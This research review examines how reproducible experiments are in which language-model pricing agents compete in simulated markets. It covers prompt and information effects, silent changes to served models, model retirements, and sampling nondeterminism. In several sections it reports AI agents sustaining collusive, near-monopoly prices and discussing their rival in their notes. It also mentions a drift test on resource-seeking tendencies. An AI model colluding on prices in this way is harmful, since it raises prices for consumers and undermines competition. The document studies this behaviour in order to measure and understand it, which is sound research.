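To find out which differences mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed parts of the first set-up separately in the standard duopoly, with five runs per variant. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the model had to choose from 21 prices and when it gave probabilities. A shorter raw history did not lower them either. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the raw history with a summary each roughly halved the price index. The two changes together lowered it further, and the complete second set-up lowered it to 0.13, or a price of about 1.53.

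The information given to the model therefore mattered much more than the form of its answer. The notes fit this result: the model discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of them when it had raw histories and visible rival prices, whether it gave one price or a set of probabilities, but in only 3 to 6 percent when it had summaries and hidden prices. Results varied widely between runs in the variants that changed the information, so five runs per variant give only a rough estimate of each effect's size.

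The effect of hiding prices also depended on the opponent. In a market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent like those in the GPT-4 experiment with one that received summaries and issued probabilities every period. When both agents could see each other's prices, the market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 periods, almost the maximum. When the second agent could not see the first's prices, the average was 0.26, still far above the competitive range's upper limit of 0.126. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that hiding prices does not always lead to competition.

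### Patience, missing data and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave competing sellers different goals and different information. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model with published weights, which they ran on their own machines. They made ten runs per condition. Each run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or at period 1,000 otherwise.

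They chose what to vary from the theory of repeated games. Suppose that two sellers charge a high price and return to the competitive price for good once either notices a cut by the other. Each seller values next period's profit at δ times this period's. Keeping the price high pays if

δ ≥ (D − H) ÷ (D − H + ρ × (H − N))

Here H is the profit at the high price, N the Bertrand–Nash profit, D the profit from undercutting for one period, and ρ the probability that the rival notices. In the standard duopoly at a price of 1.80, H is 0.327 and N is 0.223. The most profitable undercut is to about 1.61, where D is 0.364. If the rival always notices, δ must be at least 0.26. If it notices half the time, the threshold rises to 0.42, and if it never notices, no δ below 1 is enough.

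The prompt told a patient seller to use a δ of 0.95 and a myopic seller to use a δ of 0. In another condition, both sellers were patient, but one could not see its rival's prices. Keppo and colleagues later repeated these conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each one five times. The profit index in the table is calculated as if both sellers charged the average price.

| Sellers | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek profit index | GPT-5-mini price | GPT-5-mini profit index |
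|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| One without rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0.00 | 1.05 | −1.75 |

With DeepSeek, both kinds of difference lowered prices, as the theory predicts, but not all the way to the competitive level. In the theory, sellers either sustain a high price or fail to. Real agents may adjust more gradually, and a seller that cannot see its rival's price can still notice when its own sales fall.

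Hiding the rival's prices from one seller lowered the price index from 0.73 to 0.23, about the same drop as Bichler and colleagues found when they hid prices from both sellers. Because the two groups used different models, this is the best-supported effect of a set-up in these experiments.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that their main findings extend to GPT-5-mini, because its prices also fell when the sellers differed. But its profits rose, so by that measure the difference between sellers made the market more collusive. Profits rose because two patient sellers had charged so far above the monopoly price of 1.92 that they lost most of the gain from high prices, and when the sellers differed, prices fell closer to the monopoly level.

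GPT-5-mini also followed the instruction about patience poorly. A seller that cares only about current profit should charge about 1.47, as DeepSeek did, but two myopic GPT-5-mini sellers charged 1.05 and earned about a tenth of the Bertrand–Nash profit. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price patient sellers charged from 2.31 to 1.04, also far below the competitive price.

Model size made little difference to the price. When Keppo and colleagues replaced one of the two patient DeepSeek sellers with a 14-billion-parameter version, the average price fell only from 1.80 to 1.78. But the sellers took 458 periods to agree on a price instead of 195, so an experiment that stopped at period 300 could have missed the agreement.

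The stopping rule ends a run once prices are close to each other, even if they are still rising or falling together, so it may miss later changes. Lee decided against early stopping because his pilot showed that it would have cut off late price changes, more often for some models than for others.

Keppo and colleagues also tested markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek sellers. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. The next table instead uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

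| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47, as reported | Competitive price for this many sellers | Above that price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of their size, perhaps partly because it is a round number. Four sellers priced as far above their competitive price as two sellers did. Five sellers never met the convergence rule, and their figure is the lowest price in the final period, so their average price was probably higher. Collusion weakens from three sellers to five, but the reported 3 percent makes it look almost absent when prices were at least 15 percent above the competitive price.

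### Which change caused a new result

Changing the model and changing the set-up can move prices by similar amounts. Across Lee's four models, the price index ranged from 0.24 to 1.78. In Keppo and colleagues' market, replacing DeepSeek with GPT-5-mini raised the index from 0.73 to 1.86, while instructing GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion lowered it to −0.95. A replication that changes both the model and the prompt could therefore show a large change in prices, or little change because two large effects cancel out, and researchers could not tell what effect each had.

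Comparisons between studies have this problem even when the models come from the same company. With four DeepSeek sellers, the price index was 0.42 in Keppo and colleagues' experiment and 0.24 in Lee's. The two experiments used different DeepSeek models, only one of which reasoned before answering. The histories covered 100 periods in one experiment and 20 in the other, and the prompts also differed. Any of these differences could account for the gap. Lee's results for GPT are even harder to compare with the original GPT-4 experiment, because the number of firms and the length of the notes changed too.

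Changing one thing at a time solves this problem, but it can miss effects that occur only in combination. The difference in patience lowered profits with DeepSeek and raised them with GPT-5-mini, so a general rule based on either model alone would have been misleading. Testing every combination takes many more calls. Four models, two prompts, two history formats and markets of two, three or four firms make 48 combinations. At 20 runs of 200 periods each, they would take 576,000 calls, more than three times as many as Lee made. Changing one feature at a time from a two-firm baseline needs only eight combinations and 76,000 calls.

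A provider's interface can also prevent researchers from changing one setting without changing another. Bichler and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with and without reasoning. The interface accepted their temperature of 0.7 only when reasoning was off, so they had to use the provider's default when it was on. The two firms split the profit equally in the run without reasoning, while one firm took 96 percent of it in the run with reasoning. The difference could be due to the reasoning, the temperature or chance, since it comes from a single run of each set-up.

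## Observed changes in served models and their withdrawal

Lee collected his runs on two consecutive days and could not rule out that the provider had changed the DeepSeek model in between. Someone who repeats a pricing experiment months later has more reason to doubt that the model is the same. If a provider changes a model between two arms of one experiment, the result can be mistaken for a treatment effect.

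Several groups have tested served models for such changes since 2023. None used a pricing task, so their results show how often and how much served models change, but not how the changes affect prices.

### What a provider can change

A provider may release a new dated snapshot and keep the old one available. The new name lets researchers see that the model is different, and they can compare the two versions as they would any two models until the provider withdraws the old one.

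When a provider points a model alias at a new version, the researcher's existing code still works and gives no sign of the change. Unless the provider mentions the change in its documentation, the researcher can detect it only by noticing that the answers look different.

A provider may also change how it runs a model without changing the model itself. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several such changes, including different graphics chips, new versions of the software that runs on them, and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. Anthropic reported routing errors of this kind in 2025. Changes like these can alter a dated snapshot's answers even when the provider keeps its promise not to change the model.

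A served model's output also depends on the text around the request, such as the system prompt. In 2025, the version of xAI's model Grok on the social network X ran three times with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

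The best-known comparison over time, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions from eight tasks, with the temperature set to 0.1 to limit random variation. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
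|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers correctly identified as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Programs that passed their tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Programs that passed after removal of extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Critics objected that this confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability, and the study's data largely support them. GPT-4's June version called almost 99 percent of the 1,000 numbers in the first task composite. Half of the numbers were prime, so always answering "composite" would score 50 percent without any arithmetic.

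The prompt had asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version wrote an average of only four characters per answer, compared with 638 for the March version. When Chen and colleagues left out the request for reasoning, the March version scored 59.6 percent and the June version 51.0 percent, so most of the gap under the original prompt came from the June version not writing out its steps.

The programming results support the same conclusion. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the automatic judge could not process. With the marks removed, more of its programs passed than the March version's did.

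However, a change in behaviour alone can disrupt a pricing experiment. In another test, the models had to answer yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 followed this instruction 99.5 percent of the time in March and 0.5 percent in June, because the June version capitalised the answer. A formatting change this small can cause a program that extracts prices from a model's replies to fail. A model that writes much shorter answers may also record less detailed plans and insights for use in the next period.

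The June version is almost certainly gpt-4-0613, the snapshot used in the original pricing experiment. OpenAI offered two main versions of GPT-4 at the time, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, named for dates in March and June. The study therefore compares the pricing experiment's model with its predecessor. It gives no evidence that gpt-4-0613 changed after its release.

These tasks also don't show how much a typical answer changed. Chen and colleagues wanted to demonstrate that large shifts exist on simple tasks, so they had reason to report tasks where such shifts occur. They mention an earlier project, ChatLog, which automatically recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found mostly shifts of less than 5 percent on common benchmarks.

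GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27 percent of opinion questions in June than in March. When each version was run twice to measure ordinary randomness, the answers differed between runs on 2.8 percent of the questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. Repeating the runs remains a useful method, because without these figures a reader could not tell how much of the 27 percent to attribute to the new version.

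### One name, tested twice

A more recent study concerns a model alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second language model, Kimi K2, wrote the user's messages in 20-turn conversations. Graders counted harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and weighted each by its strength.

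The team tested gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August results from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark. GPT-5 graded both sets, which covered the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In October, helpful behaviour clearly outweighed harmful behaviour. Human graders, who assessed only the October conversations, scored helpful behaviour at 5.05 per turn and harmful behaviour at 1.95.

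Fourteen conversations per date is a small sample. The August data also came from a separate round of testing, so a difference in procedure could have caused the reversal. The main evidence against this is that a second alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, scored roughly the same in August and October. A difference in procedure, or a change in the simulated user, would probably have affected both models.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of gpt-5-chat-latest reversed while its version stayed the same, but the evidence does not support the claim about the version. OpenAI's documentation described the name as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot then used in ChatGPT, so the company may have moved it to a new snapshot. It may also have changed an instruction or a filter. The result is a strong reason to avoid aliases in research, but it provides little evidence about dated snapshots.

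The study also found that ChatGPT-4o scored 12.70 for harmful behaviour over the API and 7.40 on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. The difference may arise because the website adds instructions, filters or tools that the API leaves out.

Each reply in these conversations affects later ones, as in a pricing run. A test of separate questions, such as the one from 2023, could miss changes that build up this way.

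### Detecting a change from outside

A researcher can monitor a model by sending it the same set of prompts on a schedule. Because the answers vary even when the model has not changed, the researcher needs a two-sample test to judge whether two groups of answers could plausibly come from the same source.

Suppose a researcher saves the text of one pricing period and sends it to a model three times in March and three times in June. The model returns prices of 1.70, 1.70 and 1.75 in March and 1.80, 1.85 and 1.85 in June, so the averages differ by 0.117. If the model has not changed, each of the 20 ways to divide the six prices into two groups of three is equally likely. Only two divisions give a difference this large, the actual one and the one that swaps the two months, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

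With three calls per date, this permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however far apart the prices are. Five calls per date allow 252 divisions, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.008.

The choice of prompts also determines what such a test can find and what it costs. DailyBench, a public project, ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, but its creator stopped after 40 days because the runs cost $5 a day. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares the wording of the answers.

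Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper method. Some interfaces return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest next tokens. These carry much more information than the token that the software happened to draw. The team sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and repeats this several times on each date. The test statistic is

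S = (1/n) × Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens that appear in the answers, and ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two dates. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. The team needs averages because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because other customers' requests affect the calculation.

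To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), some changed by only a single step of further training. When they compared test scores from altered and unaltered models, the altered model scored higher in about 92 percent of pairs, compared with 67 percent for Gao, Liang and Guestrin's method and 88 percent for a test based on algebra questions. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the other two, respectively.

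They then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint here is one model at one company. The next table gives the total observation time across the endpoints in each group.

| Company | Endpoints | Years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Seven companies serving open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 |

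The team counted a change only if S rose far above its usual level for that endpoint and exceeded 1.0, a value that corresponds to an average shift in token probabilities by a factor of about 2.7. It would therefore have missed smaller changes. No company confirmed any of the suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to share details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

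The result for OpenAI is the best available evidence that the company does not change its models without renaming them, but it does not rule out occasional changes. If the endpoints had changed 0.43 times a year on average, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of observing no change in 6.9 years. The monitoring also began long after Fish and colleagues collected their GPT-4 data, so it cannot show whether gpt-4-0613 was stable during their experiment.

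Chauvin and colleagues could get log probabilities from only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. When the test detects a change, it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the change matters for a particular task. A shift in the response to the letter "x" may have no effect on prices, so the team recommends treating a detected change as a reason to investigate further.

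### How large a change a test can miss

Finding no change in a model is informative only if the test could have detected one. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that earlier studies of deployed models did not state how small a change they could detect. He built a test whose smallest detectable change he could determine.

Kaplan wrote questions about a model's tendencies, such as whether it would seek more resources than a task requires. The main set had 30 questions, each worded six ways. A separate language model classified each answer as aligned (in line with what the developers want) or not, and Kaplan compared the share of aligned answers before and after a change.

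He began with a null test, comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 models and settings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on this set. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the average number expected by chance.

The smallest change that such a test detects 80 percent of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80 percent of tests to reach significance. For Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points when the model reasoned before answering and 6.5 to 8 points when it did not, because its answers then varied more. Kaplan would need four times as many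 questions to halve these figures.

He also created known changes by training the models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When 75 percent of the advice was harmful, Qwen's share of aligned answers fell by 30 points with reasoning off but by only 1 point, too little to detect, with reasoning on. A test with one reasoning setting can therefore miss a change that is obvious with another. A drift test for a pricing experiment should use the experiment's own setting, which varies between experiments. GPT-5.2 ran with high reasoning effort in the duopoly, for example, whereas Lee's models did as little reasoning as possible.

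An average over many topics can also hide a change. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score stayed the same even though two of the seven shifted clearly. A model's score on a general benchmark could likewise stay the same while its pricing behaviour changes.

The changes in this study were made by deliberately training two small models, so they do not show how often real updates alter behaviour. The null test applies more widely. It would have helped with Lee's DeepSeek markets. Lee compared two batches from different days but had no repeated batches from the same day to show how much two groups of ten runs usually differ.

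To test for drift in pricing, a researcher could take saved prompts from several periods of an old run, send each one 50 times on each of two dates, and compare the prices. With five prompts this takes 500 calls, fewer than a single 300-period duopoly run. But the test covers only single decisions, so if the prices differed, the researcher would still have to repeat full runs to measure the effect on the collusion index.

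### When the model is no longer available

All of these tests require the model to still be available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The company reserves the right to act faster for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

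These notice periods are short compared with the time it takes to publish and repeat a study, and they are not always reliable. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice for models that appear to be generally available.

OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, according to a copy of its email on the company's developer forum (*Deprecation notice*). The model no longer appears in OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which includes announcements up to 10 November 2026. Researchers therefore almost certainly can't reach it through the standard API as of December 2026. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which they must arrange through its sales team.

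Many later pricing experiments face the same problem.

| Model | Pricing experiment | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | Fish and colleagues, original duopoly | 23 October 2026 |
| o3-mini | Bagaria and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5-mini | Keppo and colleagues | 11 December 2026 |
| gpt-5-nano | Lee | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Bagaria and colleagues | 23 October 2026 or 14 January 2027, depending on the version |
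| GPT-5.2 | Fish and colleagues, repetition | None announced by 10 November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Bichler and colleagues | None announced by 10 November 2026 |

Lee ran his markets in September 2026, three months after OpenAI had announced that it would shut down gpt-5-nano. Other researchers had less than three months to repeat the part of his experiment that used the model. Model versions also seem to be staying available for less time. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 was scheduled to shut down 40 months after its date, compared with 16 months for the dated version of GPT-5-mini.

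After a model is shut down, researchers can still analyse its saved outputs, and these are enough to answer some open questions about the GPT-4 experiment. Anyone with GPT-4's notes could run Garra's classification program on them, which would make the results on price wars comparable with those for DeepSeek-V3.1. Researchers could also use Keystone's saved prices alone to calculate what o3-mini charged in periods 251 to 300.

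Other questions can only be answered by running the old model again. Unless OpenAI restores access, researchers cannot extend GPT-4's markets beyond period 300, try a new prompt on the same model, run more markets to narrow the uncertainty, or check whether an odd result was a rare draw. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 is also unavailable, and a forum user's list gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026. Researchers can therefore no longer test whether the large differences between the two 2023 versions extended to prices.

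Researchers can run the same design on a successor, but this tests the new model and cannot show whether the original result reproduces. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for both gpt-5-nano and GPT-4o to help customers move their software. The recommendation does not imply that the new model sets similar prices.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models cuts researchers off from ongoing and comparative studies. The company has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again, which could allow researchers to test retired models. Until then, requests to retired models fail. Anthropic also warns that models are likely to become less reliable once it has announced their retirement, so a replication run shortly before a model is retired could have more failed calls.

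### Models that researchers can keep

Researchers can avoid these problems by using open-weight models, because a provider cannot withdraw a copy that has already been downloaded. Researchers can also choose the serving software and keep it unchanged. Years later, others can use the same model to extend the runs, try new prompts or add more markets.

This works fully only if researchers run the model themselves. Garra, for example, relied on the hosting company DeepInfra. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open-weight models at such hosting companies. That is about one change per endpoint per year. They found three changes to a version of DeepSeek-V3 on the host Fireworks within about six months. They did not monitor DeepInfra, so their data do not show whether Garra's runs were affected.

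A host may change its software or hardware, or store the weights at lower precision to save money. The same named model can therefore give different answers on two hosts, or on one host at different times. If the weights are public, a researcher can test for this by running a reference copy, sending the same prompts to it and to the host, and applying a two-sample test to the answers. This comparison isn't possible with a closed model because researchers have no independent copy to run.

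Even private copies can differ slightly. Kaplan ran his models with the same software on rented servers, and the share of aligned answers from an unmodified model still varied by up to about 3 points between servers. For most comparisons, he avoided this by running both versions side by side on one server. A pricing study could do the same with its treatments, for example by running P1 and P2 markets at the same time.

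Relying on open-weight models narrows the choice of models. Researchers with modest equipment can run only fairly small ones, while a firm that buys a pricing agent may well use a large closed model. Researchers also cannot use this approach to reproduce results from a model whose weights were never released, such as GPT-4.

Keppo and colleagues used both kinds of model. Other researchers can continue their DeepSeek experiments for as long as someone keeps the weights. The GPT-5-mini results include the puzzling case in which two patient sellers charged far more than a monopolist would. Under OpenAI's schedule, researchers will not be able to investigate that case on the same model after 11 December 2026.

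## Tests of temperature, seeds and repeated calls

Two runs of a pricing experiment can differ even when the provider changes nothing, because the software draws the model's words at random. Researchers can try to control this randomness by setting the temperature and the seed, and several groups have tested how well this works by sending the same request many times. None of their tasks involved competing sellers, so their figures are only a rough guide to pricing experiments.

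### How a model draws a price

Suppose that a model has written "1." and that three tokens could follow: "80", "75" and "70". Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the full formula for the probability of each token as

P(i) = exp(yᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

where yᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. The table applies it to made-up scores at two temperatures.

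| Price | Score | Score ÷ 0.2 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 54.7% | 92.4% |
| 1.75 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 33.1% | 7.6% |
| 1.70 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.2% | 0.05% |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.547 gives a price of 1.80, a number from 0.547 to 0.878 gives 1.75, and a higher number gives 1.70. A draw of 0.60 produces 1.75 at a temperature of 1, but 1.80 at 0.2. With a fixed seed, the software draws 0.60 again when the request is repeated.

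Without a seed, two calls with these scores return the same price 42 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 86 percent of the time at 0.2. Lowering the temperature also raises the average price from 1.77 to 1.80, because the model returns the highest-scoring price more often, and in this example that is also the highest price. Temperature can therefore affect both the collusion index and its spread between runs.

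At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. It draws no random number, so the seed has no effect. In theory, the same request should always get the same answer.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

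A model computes its scores from a very large number of such sums. If the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

Thinking Machines repeated one typical calculation 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got results identical to the last digit. It concluded that the chips' parallel design doesn't fully explain why outputs vary. Engineers often blame this design because many cores work at once and may finish in an unpredictable order.

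The order of addition changes mainly because servers process requests from several customers together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. This would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the software splits each sum between cores and adds the parts afterwards, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment.

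Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at a temperature of 0. The responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

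They then replaced the parts of the software that add numbers differently in different batches, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The repeatable software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 answers, while the standard software took 26. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can accept this delay, but those who use a model through a provider depend on the provider's choice of software.

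More precise arithmetic also helps, because smaller rounding errors change fewer close choices between tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) compares outputs across hardware, software and levels of precision. It proposes storing a model's weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculating in 32 bits, which carries about seven significant digits instead of about three.

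### Repeated calls with identical settings

Atil and colleagues tested five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with ten runs each, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. On some sets, the share of correct answers differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst run. They also counted how many questions got the same answer in all ten runs and how many got exactly the same text. The table shows results for three of the question sets, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

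| Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo: same answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo: same text | GPT-4o: same answer | GPT-4o: same text | Llama-3-70B: same answer | Llama-3-70B: same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 96.4% | 46.0% | 99.6% | 46.0% | 98.4% | 64.0% |
| Professional accounting | 91.1% | 76.6% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 69.5% | 0.0% |
| College mathematics | 89.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

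GPT-4o answered far more of the mathematics questions correctly than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its answers were less stable. Answer length may explain this, since Atil and colleagues found that models were less consistent when they wrote more. Each extra token is another chance for runs to diverge when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. A reasoning model that writes at length before naming a price has many such chances, although different chains of reasoning can still end in the same price.

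Both measures matter in a pricing experiment because the next prompt contains the model's notes as well as the prices. If two runs have identical prices but differently worded notes, their next prompts differ.

The providers' servers seem to have caused much of the variation. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own chips, without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, the model gave the same output every time. This agrees with Thinking Machines' later account.

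Agents that act over many steps are closer to a pricing run, because each step affects the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 attempts at multi-step tasks, with ten runs for each combination of model, temperature and agent software. The share of tasks solved varied from run to run even at a temperature of 0. For Qwen3-32B with one of the two agent programs, the reported variation was 0.7 percent at a temperature of 0.6 and 1.2 percent at 0. With ten runs at each temperature, chance could easily produce this gap, so it is weak evidence that a temperature of 0 increases variation.

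An average can remain steady across runs while the individual results change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs. About 96 percent of the test cases were valid each time, but the number of valid cases differed between runs for 10 requirements. A pricing experiment could likewise produce a stable average price over many markets even if every market's price changed from run to run.

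### What OpenAI promises about seeds

OpenAI added a seed setting in November 2023. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023) described the setting as a beta feature for two models, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. It did not list gpt-4-0613, the snapshot used in the original pricing experiment.

OpenAI said it would make a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and settings, but could not guarantee it. Each answer came with a system fingerprint, a code identifying the model weights, hardware and system settings that produced it. OpenAI said outputs would "mostly" be identical if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched. It expected its updates to change the fingerprint a few times a year.

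Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, was more cautious. In 2024, its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* said that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint matched. In December 2025, Microsoft still called the feature a preview and said that requests allowing longer answers are generally less repeatable.

A seed cannot correct differences in rounding. In the example with three prices, the boundary between 1.80 and 1.75 lies at 0.547. If the seeded draw falls very close to this boundary, a tiny shift in the probabilities can move the boundary past the draw and change the price. Rounding can change a seeded draw at a temperature of 1 at any token where the probability is spread over several options, while at a temperature of 0 it can change the output only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

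OpenAI has since marked its guide as archived and warns that it may be out of date. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users report that the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces lists the seed as deprecated and that the newer one, the Responses API, has no seed setting. Users in another thread, *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, got different outputs with a fixed seed and received empty fingerprints. Although these reports come from customers rather than OpenAI, they are a good reason to test whether a seed works before relying on it.

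A fingerprint is still useful where the provider returns one. If it changes during an experiment, the researcher knows that something about the service has changed, though not whether the change affects prices. If it stays the same, sampling and rounding become more likely reasons for a difference.

### Models that accept only one temperature

Researchers cannot set the temperature for many of OpenAI's recent models. Lee encountered this restriction with the GPT-5 models, and a user in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes the error message returned after requesting a temperature of 0.2. According to tests by users in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 does accept a temperature when its reasoning is off.

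OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released in September, does not support a custom temperature. Users also cannot switch off its reasoning. The entry for GPT-6.2, which followed in November, does not mention temperature.

| Model | Can the researcher choose the temperature? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 models, including gpt-5-nano | No, it is always 1 | Lee; error message |
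| GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off | Tests by users |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Only with reasoning off | Bichler and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | OpenAI |

Fish and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, so they presumably had to use the default temperature. Repeating that experiment at a temperature of 0 would require turning off the reasoning, which might itself change the prices.

GPT-6 Astra also returns no log probabilities, so researchers cannot see how close it came to choosing another token, and they cannot use Chauvin and colleagues' cheap method for detecting changes in served models.

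### How a small difference grows in a market

Suppose both firms in the standard duopoly charge 1.85 and each earns 0.333. In a repetition of the same run, the first firm's model returns 1.80 in one period. The demand formula then gives the first firm a profit of 0.353 and the second 0.307. In the next period, the first model's input shows that a lower price raised its firm's profit, while the second model's input shows that the rival undercut its firm, whose profit fell by 8 percent. Both models may therefore set different prices than in the original run.

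The chance of avoiding every such difference falls quickly with the number of calls. If each call has a probability ε of returning a different price, a run of N calls repeats its whole price path with probability

(1 − ε)ᴺ

If each of the 600 calls in a 300-period duopoly run has a 1 percent chance of returning a different price, the probability that the whole price path repeats is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. If the chance per call is 0.1 percent, that probability is about 55 percent. The table also covers Lee's four-firm markets and a duopoly run as long as Keystone's.

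| Market | Calls | 1% of calls differ | 0.1% differ | 0.01% differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, 300 periods | 600 | 0.2% | 55% | 94% |
| Four firms, 200 periods | 800 | 0.03% | 45% | 92% |
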